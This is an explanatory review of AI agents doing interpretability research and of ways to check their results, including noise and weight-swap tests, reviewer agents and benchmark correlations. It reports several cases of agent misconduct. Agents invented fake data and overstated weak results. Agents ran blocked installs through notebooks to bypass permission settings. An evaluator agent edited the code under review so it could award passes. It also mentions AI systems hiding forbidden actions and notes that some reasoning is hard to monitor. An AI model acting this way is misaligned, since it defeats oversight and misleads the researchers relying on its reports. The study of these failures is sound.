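An agent can also guess the answer without having seen it. Each time the researchers asked Claude about the entity-tracking circuit, it said it didn't recognise the circuit, but it often went on to propose that early heads link each object to its box, middle heads store the link, and late heads find the requested box and copy the object. This broadly agrees with the published account, probably because any model that solves the task has to do something similar. Claude got details wrong. For example, it placed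 the late heads in layers 8 to 11, but the published value fetchers are in layers 14 to 29. Because the judge only compares descriptions of roles, a good guess about the general algorithm could still get much of the credit.

Instructions offer only limited protection, because they don't show where an answer came from. *ReplicationBench* (2025), which tests agents on astrophysics papers, forbids them to guess any result that they haven't written code to compute. Haklay's agent had a similar instruction to rely only on experimental results. Khan and colleagues' test on Llama 3 8B used an addition circuit from a paper that came out after the reported training cutoffs of the three commercial models. This makes recall unlikely, though the models could still guess.

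### Adding noise to the experiments

To find out whether Claude was using its experimental results on the IOI circuit, Haklay and colleagues corrupted them. They randomly shuffled the numbers that each tool returned and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

result = (1 − α) · real + α · shuffled

The results are real at α = 0 and fully shuffled at α = 1. The accuracy of both systems' descriptions hardly changed up to α = 0.7, then dropped substantially.

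An invented example shows how much information is left at 0.7. A head gives 0.8 of its attention to "Mary" and 0.05 to each of four other words, and the shuffle moves the 0.8 to "store".

| α | "Mary" | "store" | Each other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.050 |
| 0.7 | 0.275 | 0.575 | 0.050 |
| 0.9 | 0.125 | 0.725 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.800 | 0.050 |

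At 0.7, "Mary" still gets over five times as much attention as the three words the shuffle left unchanged. If the false peak lands on a different word in each prompt, only the right name stands out every time, so a careful reader could still work out what the head does. The steady accuracy up to 0.7 could therefore come from memory or from good use of noisy evidence, as Haklay and colleagues acknowledge.

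The drop above 0.7 is more informative because it means memory alone can't explain Claude's performance. If Claude had ignored the experiments and recited the published roles, noise would have made no difference.

Memory could still have helped a great deal. Claude might remember the six published roles and use the experiments only to decide which one fits each head, which is much easier than discovering the roles. Its accuracy would still collapse once the evidence became useless. Or Claude might remember the answer for a particular head but follow the corrupted results because its instructions told it to. The test covers only the IOI circuit, so it can't show how much informed guessing contributed on the other five circuits. A more direct test would give the agent one head's results under another head's number. An agent working from memory would describe the head with that number instead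 of the head that produced the results.

### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a score that doesn't need a published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's behaviour nearly unchanged. For each pair of heads in a circuit, the researchers swapped the weights that determine where a head attends (the KQ part) and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They then did the same with the weights that determine what it copies (the OV part). The distance between the heads is

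dist = ½ · (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities before the swap, P, with those after it, Q:

JSD = ½ · D(P ‖ M) + ½ · D(Q ‖ M)

where M is the average of P and Q, and D is the KL divergence. It is zero if the swap changes nothing. If swapping the KQ parts gives a JSD of 0.01 and swapping the OV parts gives 0.09, the distance is ½ · (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.2. The researchers measured these distances on 40 examples per task.

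A silhouette score then measures how well a grouping fits the distances. For each head,

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the head's average distance to the other members of its group and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score for the whole grouping is the average over all heads. It approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and it is negative when heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

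Suppose two name movers are 0.1 apart, two induction heads are 0.2 apart, and every name mover is 0.4 from every induction head. With the correct grouping, each name mover scores (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.4 = 0.75 and each induction head scores (0.4 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 0.5, for an average of 0.625. If each group contains one head of each kind, the average is about −0.31.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best | Single pass, average | Single pass, best |
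|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| IOI, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

These results omit the greater-than circuit because a silhouette score requires at least two groups. The measure covers only attention heads, and all the heads in that circuit belong to one published group.

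On every circuit, the agent's average score was lower than the published groups' score and higher than the score for random groups of the same sizes. The agent scored higher than the single pass on two circuits and lower on three, so its experiments didn't consistently improve its results on this measure either.

On four of the five circuits, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree more with the published groups, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.74. On Pythia the correlation was close to zero. These results give some support to the main use Haklay and colleagues suggest for the score, running an agent several times and keeping the most coherent grouping. The best grouping of the acronym circuit scored higher than the experts' own, but it was the best of 15 attempts and the experts had one, so the higher score doesn't mean it was more accurate.

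Analysts usually describe a silhouette score just above 0.25 as weak, and all the published groupings score lower than that. The groups may be less coherent than their labels suggest. The swaps may also exaggerate differences between heads, because a head adapts to its own layer and its weights might not work in another layer even if the two heads do the same job. Groups of one head also lower the score, because they count as zero by convention, and four of the seven Pythia groups have only one head.

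The most serious limitation is that the score doesn't depend on the descriptions. If Claude correctly grouped the three name movers but described them as previous-token heads, the score would be the same. Heads that barely affect the output on the 40 examples also end up close together, whatever their function. Other heads may compensate for a swap, making the two swapped heads look more alike than they are. McDougall and colleagues found that when researchers ablate the name movers in GPT-2, the two negative heads account for 39% of the compensation by later heads.

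### Testing a description on the network

A description precise enough to run as code can be tested without an answer key. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write Python programs that predict a head's attention pattern from the text alone. They compared the predicted pattern Â with the real one A using

IoU = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

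which is 1 for a perfect match. With the best program for each head, the average was 0.69 for GPT-2 and 0.79 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The researchers then replaced the real attention patterns with the programs' output while the model was running. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. Programs for a different kind of head raised it by more than 1,000% before they had replaced even a tenth of the heads, so the content of the program clearly matters.

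A small loss of performance can make a program look better than it is, because many of the easiest heads to imitate contribute little. In TinyLlama, another small model, removing heads altogether did no more harm than replacing them with programs until about a quarter of the heads were gone. The programs also describe only where a head attends, and the original weights still determine what it copies. Weight swaps cover both parts of a head but, unlike program replacement, can't detect a false description.

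The faithfulness score for circuits doesn't need a published explanation either. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the better of two circuits of the same size gets the better score. The study used circuits from four automated methods on four tasks and judged each circuit by how well it reproduced the model's answers on new prompts. The worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

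The researchers think the score ranks some circuits wrongly because computing it requires replacing the rest of the network. This changes the inputs to the parts that remain, so a circuit can score well because it happens to work with the replacements. When the researchers restored some of the original signals in 100 persistent cases, 96 of the wrong rankings reversed. But their test of which circuit is better also replaces the rest of the network, so it can't establish which one is closer to the real mechanism.

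Scores for feature labels have a similar weakness. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues tested four scoring methods on two models and found that the scores depend heavily on how researchers set up the labelling and scoring. A difference between the scores in two papers may therefore have little to do with the features.

### Comparing the sources of ground truth

Each source of right answers supports a different kind of conclusion.

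| Source | What a good score can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Published analyses of real circuits | The agent reaches conclusions similar to the experts' on a normally trained model | Whether the agent worked them out from its experiments, or whether the experts were right |
| Synthetic circuits built from known programs | The agent can work out the role of a component when researchers know the role from the program | Whether it would succeed on larger circuits, with backups and components that do several jobs |
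| Behaviours planted by training | The agent can find something hidden without knowing where to look | Whether it understands the mechanism, or would find behaviours that arise in ordinary training |
| No answer key | A grouping or an executable description fits how the network responds to intervention | Whether a description in words is true, unless the test uses that description to make predictions |

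A good score against a published circuit is the weakest evidence that an agent can do research, because it has too many other possible explanations. Disagreements with published circuits can be more useful. The doubts about head 2.6 and the value fetchers arose because the agent's findings didn't match the answer key, and anyone can check them with a few hundred prompts. Synthetic circuits are better for comparing agents, as long as the agents haven't memorised the programs behind them. Scores that need no answer key are best for choosing between runs on the same circuit, because the measure's limitations then apply to every run.

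The addition circuit in Llama 3 avoids several of these problems because it comes from a normally trained model and the agents had no published roles to recite. Building this kind of answer key takes a lot of work for a single circuit, and the key can contain the same errors as any other human analysis. The roles are also public now, so later models may learn them in training, which would make the key less useful as a test.

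## Research agents in daily use and the review of their results

Researchers who use agents in their daily work rarely have an answer key, so they have to decide for themselves whether to believe each result. Agents can also produce results much faster than people can check them.

### Experiments and software

*You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes several months of using research agents at Goodfire, an interpretability startup. Goodfire distinguishes between agents that develop software, which should produce a program that keeps working, and agents that run experiments, which should reach a true conclusion. AI companies have mostly built agents for software because there is far more public code to train on than records of good experiments, more customers want help with software, and most agent benchmarks measure it.

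A software agent can run a project's tests and keep editing until they pass, but a research agent has no such test for whether an experiment is finished or its result is correct. It has to judge when to accept a negative result and when to try another method, which human researchers learn from experience. It also lacks much of the background. A developer can learn most of what they need to add a feature from the current code, but the history of a research project is often in chat threads and in people's memories of which ideas failed.

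Jupyter notebooks helped Goodfire's agents more than any other tool. A notebook runs code in short cells and keeps the results in memory between them. Coding agents usually write a whole script and run it from the start. If the script takes several minutes to load a large target model and then fails on a trivial error, the agent has to load the model again. In a notebook, the agent loads the model once and reruns only the faulty cell. Most of the coding errors that Khan and colleagues found are of this kind and easy to fix.

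Notebooks also make review easier, because each one holds the code, results and notes for one experiment. Without them, agents tended to leave folders of near-identical scripts with names like "run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py". But a notebook can let an agent get around its restrictions. When permission settings stopped agents from installing software through the command line, some ran the same command in the notebook, where the settings didn't apply.

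Goodfire gave its agent, Scribe, a model of DNA called Evo 2, an SAE for that model and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to "find interesting SAE features". One of the features it picked responds to ribosomal RNA genes. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported it in their paper on Evo 2. The agent's instructions didn't mention the feature, though the language model behind the agent could have learned about it in training.

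In other trials, Scribe steered an image generator using the difference between the generator's activations on smiling and frowning faces, and found sets of neurons that GPT-2 uses to recite the digits of pi. It also found a direction in a vision model's weights that researchers could remove to reduce unwanted memorisation. Goodfire chose these examples and doesn't report how often the agent failed.

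An agent's wide knowledge can help with this work. If Evo 2 behaves differently at the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA, an agent can recognise them as the three codons that end a gene's protein-coding sequence, which a machine-learning specialist might miss.

Goodfire released its notebook tool with a suite of interpretability tasks from several papers. The tasks include finding circuits, finding neurons that behave consistently and analysing linear probes. The company uses the suite as a rough guide and doesn't call it a benchmark, because it hasn't audited the tasks rigorously and an agent can do badly just by formatting its answer wrongly.

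### A bias towards good news

Goodfire found that its agents leaned towards optimism, which showed partly in the shortcuts they took. An agent that couldn't download a dataset might generate fake data instead, and explain that the figure would show the trend "we'd expect to see".

Agents also presented weak results as good ones. Goodfire gives the example of an F1 score of 0.5 described as "meaningful signal". The F1 score combines a detector's precision P, the share of its detections that are right, with its recall R, the share of real cases it detects:

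F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If half the test cases are positive, a detector that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. An F1 of 0.5 would then be worse than using no information at all. For a rare property, 0.5 could be quite good, so readers can learn very little from the score without a baseline. Agents also wrote up the one input in 100 that had worked, and sometimes mistook a bug for a major result, accepting 100% accuracy from an obviously flawed experiment.

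Goodfire's main remedy is a second model that acts as a critic. It can review a finished experiment or interrupt one when the agent seems to be taking a shortcut. A researcher can also ask it about another agent's session that is still running. In one case, GPT-5 read a transcript of Claude Sonnet 4's work and spotted an error in the code. Goodfire doesn't report how many errors its critics missed or how often they raised false alarms.

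Goodfire also runs several agents on the same question. If one finds something useful, the effort was worthwhile, and if they all agree, Goodfire treats that as a replication. But running more agents also makes a false finding more likely. If each of ten independent agents has a 5% chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A researcher who reads only the most exciting report will therefore often be reading a mistake. Agreement is better evidence, but it is weaker when all ten agents run on the same model and tend to make the same errors.

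### Investigations that need an answer

Such errors do more harm when someone is waiting to act on the result, and the large labs are moving toward work with more immediate uses. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete understanding of how networks work, but over the past year has turned to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a similar change at Google DeepMind.

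One of Anthropic's reasons is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is a series of incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. These cases have no planted answer to check against, so an agent that interprets its results too optimistically could give investigators a neat but wrong explanation.

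Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes that the public should be able to see how much AI research AI systems do and how well people oversee the agents involved. These measures cover AI development as a whole and would not show whether an agent's account of a circuit is right.

### Whether neurons are already legible

Agents would have an easier job if they could study a network's own neurons instead of SAE features. Training an SAE takes compute, and its features only approximate the original activations. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he presents as a working hypothesis, that researchers can mostly do without SAEs. They could examine neurons and circuits directly and test explanations with "experiments at agentic scale". Cammarata works at Goodfire and co-wrote the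 2023 OpenAI study in which most explanations of neurons scored poorly.

Cammarata's first piece of evidence comes from InceptionV1, the vision model in which one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, after which 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. This suggests that the model's poor design, rather than its limited size, had made them hard to interpret.

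He also trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories. For example, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large one has several, each for a specific kind. If superposition were the explanation, the smaller networks should instead have combined more unrelated concepts in each neuron.

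The second part concerns language models. A neuron in Qwen3-32B can have positive or negative activations, and each side is called a "neuron pole". From preliminary audits, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of these poles have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. OpenAI's 2023 project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, though it used a different model and different criteria.

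Cammarata explains most of the remaining oddities by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect new things related to what it already detects during training. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

These percentages depend heavily on the definition of a single job, as Cammarata acknowledges. Weak activations are part of the problem, since a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. The "buffer" label missed Buffy for a similar reason. The word "related" is also vague, since a language model can find a link between almost any two topics.

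An auditor could easily check for this by mixing the example texts of two randomly chosen neurons, presenting them as one neuron and counting how often the judge calls the two jobs related. Running the same audit on an untrained network would also help. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) cites an earlier paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, whose title shows why a high score alone isn't enough.

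The response to the essay was mixed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, mentions one researcher who called the essay the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would give the public unrealistic expectations. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture much.

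Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they need not contradict each other. A list of what every neuron responds to would not explain how thousands of neurons and attention heads work together to produce an answer. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question, and says that some readers have taken his claims too far. He and his colleagues plan to publish technical results on modern language models.

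If he is right, the labelling would be affordable, but finding out which descriptions are wrong would be harder. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, and describing them all would cost roughly $10,000 at the rate Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimated for their agent with GPT-4o mini.

### Rerunning the research

Agents can do some of that checking. Bai and colleagues built an evaluator, MechEvalAgent, that runs on Claude Code and uses Goodfire's notebook tool. They tested it on 30 interpretability projects. Agents produced 20 of these, ten by replicating published work and ten by investigating open questions such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories from human researchers.

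The evaluator receives the plan, the code, a guide to the code and the final report, and marks each item on a checklist "pass" or "fail".

| Area | What the evaluator checks |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Whether the conclusions match the recorded results, the code follows the plan, the effects are large enough to matter, the choices have reasons and the report gives error bars or significance tests |
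| Reproducibility | Whether the code runs and computes what it should, and whether a repeat of the experiment gives numbers within 5% of the original |
| Generalisability | Whether the finding holds on a new model and on new data, and whether a new method works on a similar task |

A fresh session of the same model repeats the experiment with access to the plan and the code but not the report, so it can't copy the conclusions. Another agent then compares the two sets of results. The generalisability checks are lenient because one successful example is enough to pass. The researchers ran the whole evaluation three times, and a project passed a check only if it passed in every run.

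More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence. Six of the ten human projects reported adequate measures of uncertainty, but none of the 20 agent projects did. Otherwise, people and agents had similar overall pass rates.

Some of the errors would have been very hard to see in a report. One agent, studying how a model predicts acronyms, gave a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for its circuit. When the evaluator repeated the experiment, it got 0.72. The research agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the human reviewer missed this. The true figure was better than the reported one, but the same shortcut could just as easily have hidden a bad result. Another agent claimed to have found the circuit that recognises unanswerable questions, but its own data showed that removing this circuit had only 0.73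 times the effect of removing random components.

Human work had errors too. A repository for a paper on erasing concepts from language models lacked the code for two of the reported analyses, and another repository contained a notebook file that wouldn't open.

The evaluator agreed with human experts on more than 80% of checks, but one that always answered "pass" would have agreed with them about 85% of the time, because the experts found only 87 failures in what must have been roughly 600 checks. The evaluator's results on failures are more informative. It caught 67 of the 87, or 77%, and reported another 51 that the experts had not noted.

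Some of the 51 may not be real. Some come from different readings of the checklist. For example, people and the evaluator agreed on whether code was redundant only 30 to 40% of the time. The strict rule also counts a failure that appears in just one of the three runs. When Bai and colleagues required two runs to agree, agreement with the experts rose to 89.4%. The experts rated the quality of the evaluator's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they were three of the paper's authors, and only one reviewed each project.

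The 20 failures that only people found tended to involve interpretation. In a project on multilingual instructions, an agent reported that a neuron had a support value of +0.13 for the task as a whole, but a human reviewer noticed that the number came from translation alone. In another project, the evaluator was more accurate than the reviewer, who criticised an agent for switching target models without giving a reason. The code showed that the agent switched only if the first model failed to load.

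The evaluator showed the same optimism that Goodfire saw in its research agents. In early runs it sometimes edited the code under review so that it could give a pass, even though its instructions forbade this. After the researchers restricted its access to files and tracked every change, it still used ambiguities in the checklist to avoid giving negative feedback.

### Errors that agents share

A fresh session of the same model can catch a missing step in a plan, but it is much less likely to catch a mistake that the model makes every time. For example, if a model consistently fails to count the marker at the start of the text, it would read each activation one position too early in both the original experiment and the replication, and the two would agree on a wrong result.

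Two different models can also share an error if they depend on the same tool. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) tested agents and verifiers with tool outputs that left out important information. In one test, the user asked how many documents in an archive dated from 1920, and a search tool returned "Found 20 document(s)" for that year. If such a tool shows only the first 20 matches and its output omits this limit, neither the agent nor the verifier can detect that there are more. When the researchers restored the missing information, agents overclaimed much less and verifiers reversed most of their verdicts. Tests about where information came from were a partial exception.

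Cammarata describes a case like this in interpretability. A tool reported that a neuron for the *Titanic* had several unrelated functions. In many of the texts that activated it, the neuron was predicting that the next word would be "boat", but the tool showed only the words before each activation. However many judges read that output, they could all have agreed that the neuron's functions were unrelated.

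Letting a judge investigate for itself doesn't fully solve the problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gave judges tools and the full record of an agent's work, then added one misleading hint from a supposed earlier screening. The main measure was

harmful flip rate = (verdicts that were right without the hint and wrong with it) / (verdicts that were right without the hint)

The rate was above zero for all four judges on every dataset. A confident research report could have a similar effect on its reviewer. This is a good reason to hide the report from an agent that repeats the experiment, as Bai and colleagues did.

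A model judge can do more damage when another system acts on its verdicts automatically. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that judges miss defects when they lack access to the evidence, and that automatic revision based on their reports can introduce new defects and leave the result worse than if nothing had been changed. It recommends testing each repair with something independent of both the judge and the system that acts on its reports. Systems that rewrite feature labels until a model judge approves them face this risk, and they can get an independent check by running new texts through the target model.

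Test data can also be flawed. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* identifies patterns in public data for evaluating feature labels that could be used to inflate scores without improving the explanations. This happens if the explainer and the judge both pick up on such a pattern.

Barez and colleagues also worry that, in the longer term, people may trust automated results too much because they look thorough. They add that if developers use interpretability results to improve the models that then do interpretability, errors may reinforce themselves while the scores go up. They rate automated interpretability's robustness to deception as low, partly because an explainer could in principle write misleading explanations that automated oversight doesn't catch.

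### Safeguards and the cost of checking

Their survey proposes five layers of protection:

1. Human experts review a random sample of explanations, for example 5%, without knowing which ones have already passed or failed automatic checks.
2. The system explains the same part several times, with different settings or different models. Disagreement triggers a review, and activation patching tests a share of the explanations.
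3. Auditors build features designed to fool the system and see whether it falls for them.
4. The system states how confident it is, and researchers measure its error rate on parts whose function they already know.
5. Regulators treat automated explanations as hypotheses until people or causal tests have confirmed them, and have them reassessed when the target model changes.

The second layer requires the fewest resources, but repeated runs of one model catch mainly random errors. Using different models should catch more errors. Patching should catch even more, because its result depends on the target model and not on another judge's opinion. The fourth layer depends on the quality of the answer key, which can be a problem because some of the roles described in published circuits are doubtful.

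The survey also describes agents that check one another for deception, an approach it sums up as "AI to catch AI" and credits to a 2026 research agenda by Barez. These checks could detect an explainer that deliberately misleads people. They work less well if the monitors share the explainer's weaknesses, and the survey doesn't treat them as a replacement for human judgement in high-stakes decisions.

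Human review is slow at this scale. At one label per minute, reviewing a 5% sample of a million labels (50,000 labels) would take one person about five months of full-time work. Estimating the overall error rate takes much less time. A random sample of 1,000 labels is enough to estimate it to within about three percentage points, and can be reviewed in about 17 hours.

However, the smaller sample is nearly useless for finding rare errors. If 100 of the million labels give a harmless description to a dangerous feature, a sample of 1,000 has only a 10% chance of including at least one of them. The 5% sample would include about five. Barez and colleagues suggest that people concentrate on features whose descriptions mention something relevant to safety. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it would miss these 100 because their descriptions look harmless.

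Experiments take longer to check than labels. The experts in Bai's study spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project, from one hour for a replication to 3.35 hours for a human repository. At that average, a group whose agents finished 20 projects a week would need 44 hours of expert review. The automated evaluator usually took less than half an hour for an agent's project and about an hour for a human one, so it makes sense to run it first and have people start with the failures.

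People would still have to review some of the projects that pass. The evaluator can confirm that the code runs and the numbers match, but someone has to judge whether the experiment tested the claim well, whether an obvious control is missing and whether the conclusion goes further than the data. This is hard even for experts, who agreed with each other only modestly when they rated test plans for Khan and colleagues.

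Goodfire calls human checking the main bottleneck, and says its researchers now spend more of their time planning, supervising and reviewing, as the head of a laboratory would. It considers a backlog of unreviewed experiments less harmful than a backlog of unreviewed software. A team may be unable to make its own changes to a program that nobody understands. An unread notebook causes no such problem unless another agent bases its next experiment on the notebook's conclusion.

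## How the ability relates to scores on standard benchmarks

If scores on general benchmarks predicted how well a model can study another network, a research team could choose its agent without running special tests. New models come out every few weeks, most with general benchmark scores. The agent comparisons on features and circuits cover at most ten models, some of which were already out of date when the results appeared.

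### Four models on two tests

Tan and colleagues compared their feature-finding scores with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many general tests into one number. Four of their ten agents ran on models with index scores measured at a similar level of reasoning effort. The table also shows the four groups of concepts that make up the overall feature-finding score.

| Model | Index | Overall | Languages (6 tasks) | Everyday (2) | Professional (8) | Reports (4) |
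|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52 | 65.4 | 51.3 | 63.9 | 73.4 | 71.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 51 | 62.9 | 54.5 | 66.0 | 72.1 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 57.3 | 40.7 | 55.6 | 65.3 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47 | 59.6 | 38.5 | 54.4 | 70.7 | 71.5 |

They used Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the scores themselves and compares only the order of the models:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

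Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's positions on the two lists. Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 come first and second on both. Sol is third on the index and fourth overall on the feature task, while Gemini is fourth on the index and third on the task, so the squared differences add up to 2. That gives ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, which Tan and colleagues call a strong correlation.

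A ρ of 0.8 is high, but with only four models, two unrelated tests would agree at least this well one time in six. Four models can finish in 24 different orders. One matches the index exactly and three differ from it by a single swap of neighbours, and only these four give a ρ of 0.8 or higher. If the comparison had included all ten agents, fewer than one random order in 200 would have reached 0.8.

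The actual scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.90, but with four models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.45 to almost 1.

Of the three components of the overall score, selectivity agrees best with the index, with a ρ of 1.0, while rank and steering each have a ρ of 0.4. A random order reaches 0.4 or higher nine times in 24, so those two figures are close to uninformative. The perfect match on selectivity would happen by chance only once in 24, but it depends on Grok beating Sol by 0.08 points, when each agent's selectivity varied by nearly a full point from run to run. If those two had swapped places, ρ would have been 0.8 here too.

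The correlation varies between groups of concepts. For languages, everyday concepts and professional topics, ρ is again 0.8. For the four tasks about specialised reports it is about −0.1, because Gemini, with the lowest index score, ties for first place and Grok comes last. Kimi K3, which had the best overall score of the ten agents but was not among the four models, came first on professional topics and last on reports. With only four tasks, one or two bad choices can move an agent several places, so these results are probably weak evidence about reports as such. But they do suggest that another set of 20 concepts could have produced a noticeably different correlation.

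### Small and large differences in capability

The four models lie within five index points of one another, and correlations tend to be weaker in a narrow range. If R is the correlation across all models, the correlation to expect in a narrower group is

r = uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²)

where u is the spread of index scores in the group divided by the spread across all models. Suppose R is 0.9 and the group has a fifth of the full spread. Then r is 0.18 / √(0.19 + 0.0324), or about 0.38. The weak correlations for rank and steering are therefore compatible with a strong relationship between general capability and interpretability overall. Unfortunately, a research team usually has to choose between a few leading models, and within such a group the index would be a poor guide even if R were 0.9.

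Larger differences in capability do seem to matter. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model, did far worse on the synthetic circuits than the three commercial models did, and in *FIND* the strongest model learned the most from its own experiments. Using a stronger model made little difference to the labels Paulo and colleagues collected, but those models only had to summarise texts chosen for them. A stronger model probably helps more when it can choose the evidence itself.

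Comparing a model with its predecessor is another way to look for an effect, because both come from the same company. As expected, Claude Opus 5 scored 2.8 points higher than Opus 4.8 in the feature task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.9 points higher than GPT-5.5. But neither comparison is very convincing, because Opus 4.8's score had a standard deviation of 5.4 points across its three runs, and Sol ran in different software from GPT-5.5.

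### Rankings by skill

Using a single index also means assuming that the skills involved improve together, which they don't always do. In the circuit tests by Khan and colleagues, GPT-5.4 planned the soundest experiments, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the code that ran most reliably. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the best descriptions of the synthetic circuits but came last of three on the addition circuit in Llama 3.

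GPT-5.4 would have ranked first on a planning benchmark and last on a programming benchmark. Explaining a circuit takes both skills, and GPT-5.4 left more components without a confirmed hypothesis than the other two commercial models.

General indexes hide differences of the same kind. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also puts many benchmarks on one scale. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. When Lee calculated the index for mathematics alone, Astra set a record of 170. On software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

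A team choosing a model for interpretability might reasonably give more weight to the software score, because an agent has to write code for nearly every experiment. That score would help predict whether the experiments will run, but not whether they test the right thing, as GPT-5.4's results show.

### How much of a score belongs to the harness

In the comparison with the Artificial Analysis index, Sol worked in Codex and the other three models worked in Cursor. The index doesn't measure how well a model works in either tool, so Sol's position on the feature task could partly reflect Codex. Sol was only 2.3 points behind Gemini. If Codex lowered Sol's score by more than that, Sol would have finished ahead of Gemini without it, as on the index, and ρ would have been 1.0. The three models in Cursor finished in index order, but that would happen by chance one time in six.

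The obvious solution is to run every model in both harnesses. The average difference between Codex and Cursor would show the effect of the harness, and the average difference between two models would show the effect of the model. This would also show whether some models work especially well in one harness, which seems likely when the same company makes the model and the harness.

Khan and colleagues did half of this experiment by running Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two harnesses. Claude's descriptions of whole tasks were equally accurate in both, but its code ran without errors 94% of the time in HyVE and 69% of the time in Claude Code. That gap is larger than the one between Claude and Gemini in HyVE. The two harnesses led Claude to write different experiments, which may explain some of the gap.

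Changing one part of a harness can change which model looks better. When HyVE ran without its observation stage, Claude's 12-point lead over GPT-5.4 in describing tasks disappeared, and the success rate of Gemini's code dropped from 80% to 61%.

These effects are large compared with the five-point spread among the four models on the Artificial Analysis index, although the scales differ. A team that already has access to a strong model may gain more by spending a week improving the tools than by waiting for a model with a slightly higher score.

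### What each kind of benchmark rewards

Many of the tests behind a general index are sets of questions with an answer key. The questions can be extremely hard, but someone has already chosen them and made sure they have answers. The model doesn't have to work out which measurement would answer a question, or whether it has enough information to answer it.

The tasks in benchmarks for AI research are closer to what an interpretability agent does. In MLE-bench (2025), agents compete in machine-learning contests by training a model and submitting its predictions. In PaperBench (2025), they reproduce published papers by writing the code and running the experiments. An agent that does well on either can handle large programs and recover from errors, and many interpretability experiments fail because the agent lacks these skills.

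Contests and paper-reproduction tasks both leave out some of the hardest decisions. In a contest, an agent can try dozens of approaches and keep the one that predicts best, without knowing why it works. When an agent reproduces a paper, the original researchers have already chosen the question and the experiments. An agent studying an unfamiliar component has to think of the competing explanations itself, find an experiment that would come out differently depending on which is true, and recognise when the result is too weak to support any of them.

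SAEScientist-Bench requires more of this than a contest does, because agents have to write their own test texts. But it scores only the feature an agent submits, not the agent's reasons for choosing it. This makes it somewhat like a contest with a single right answer, which may be one reason its scores seem to track a general index so closely. The correlation might well be weaker on a test that also graded the explanation.

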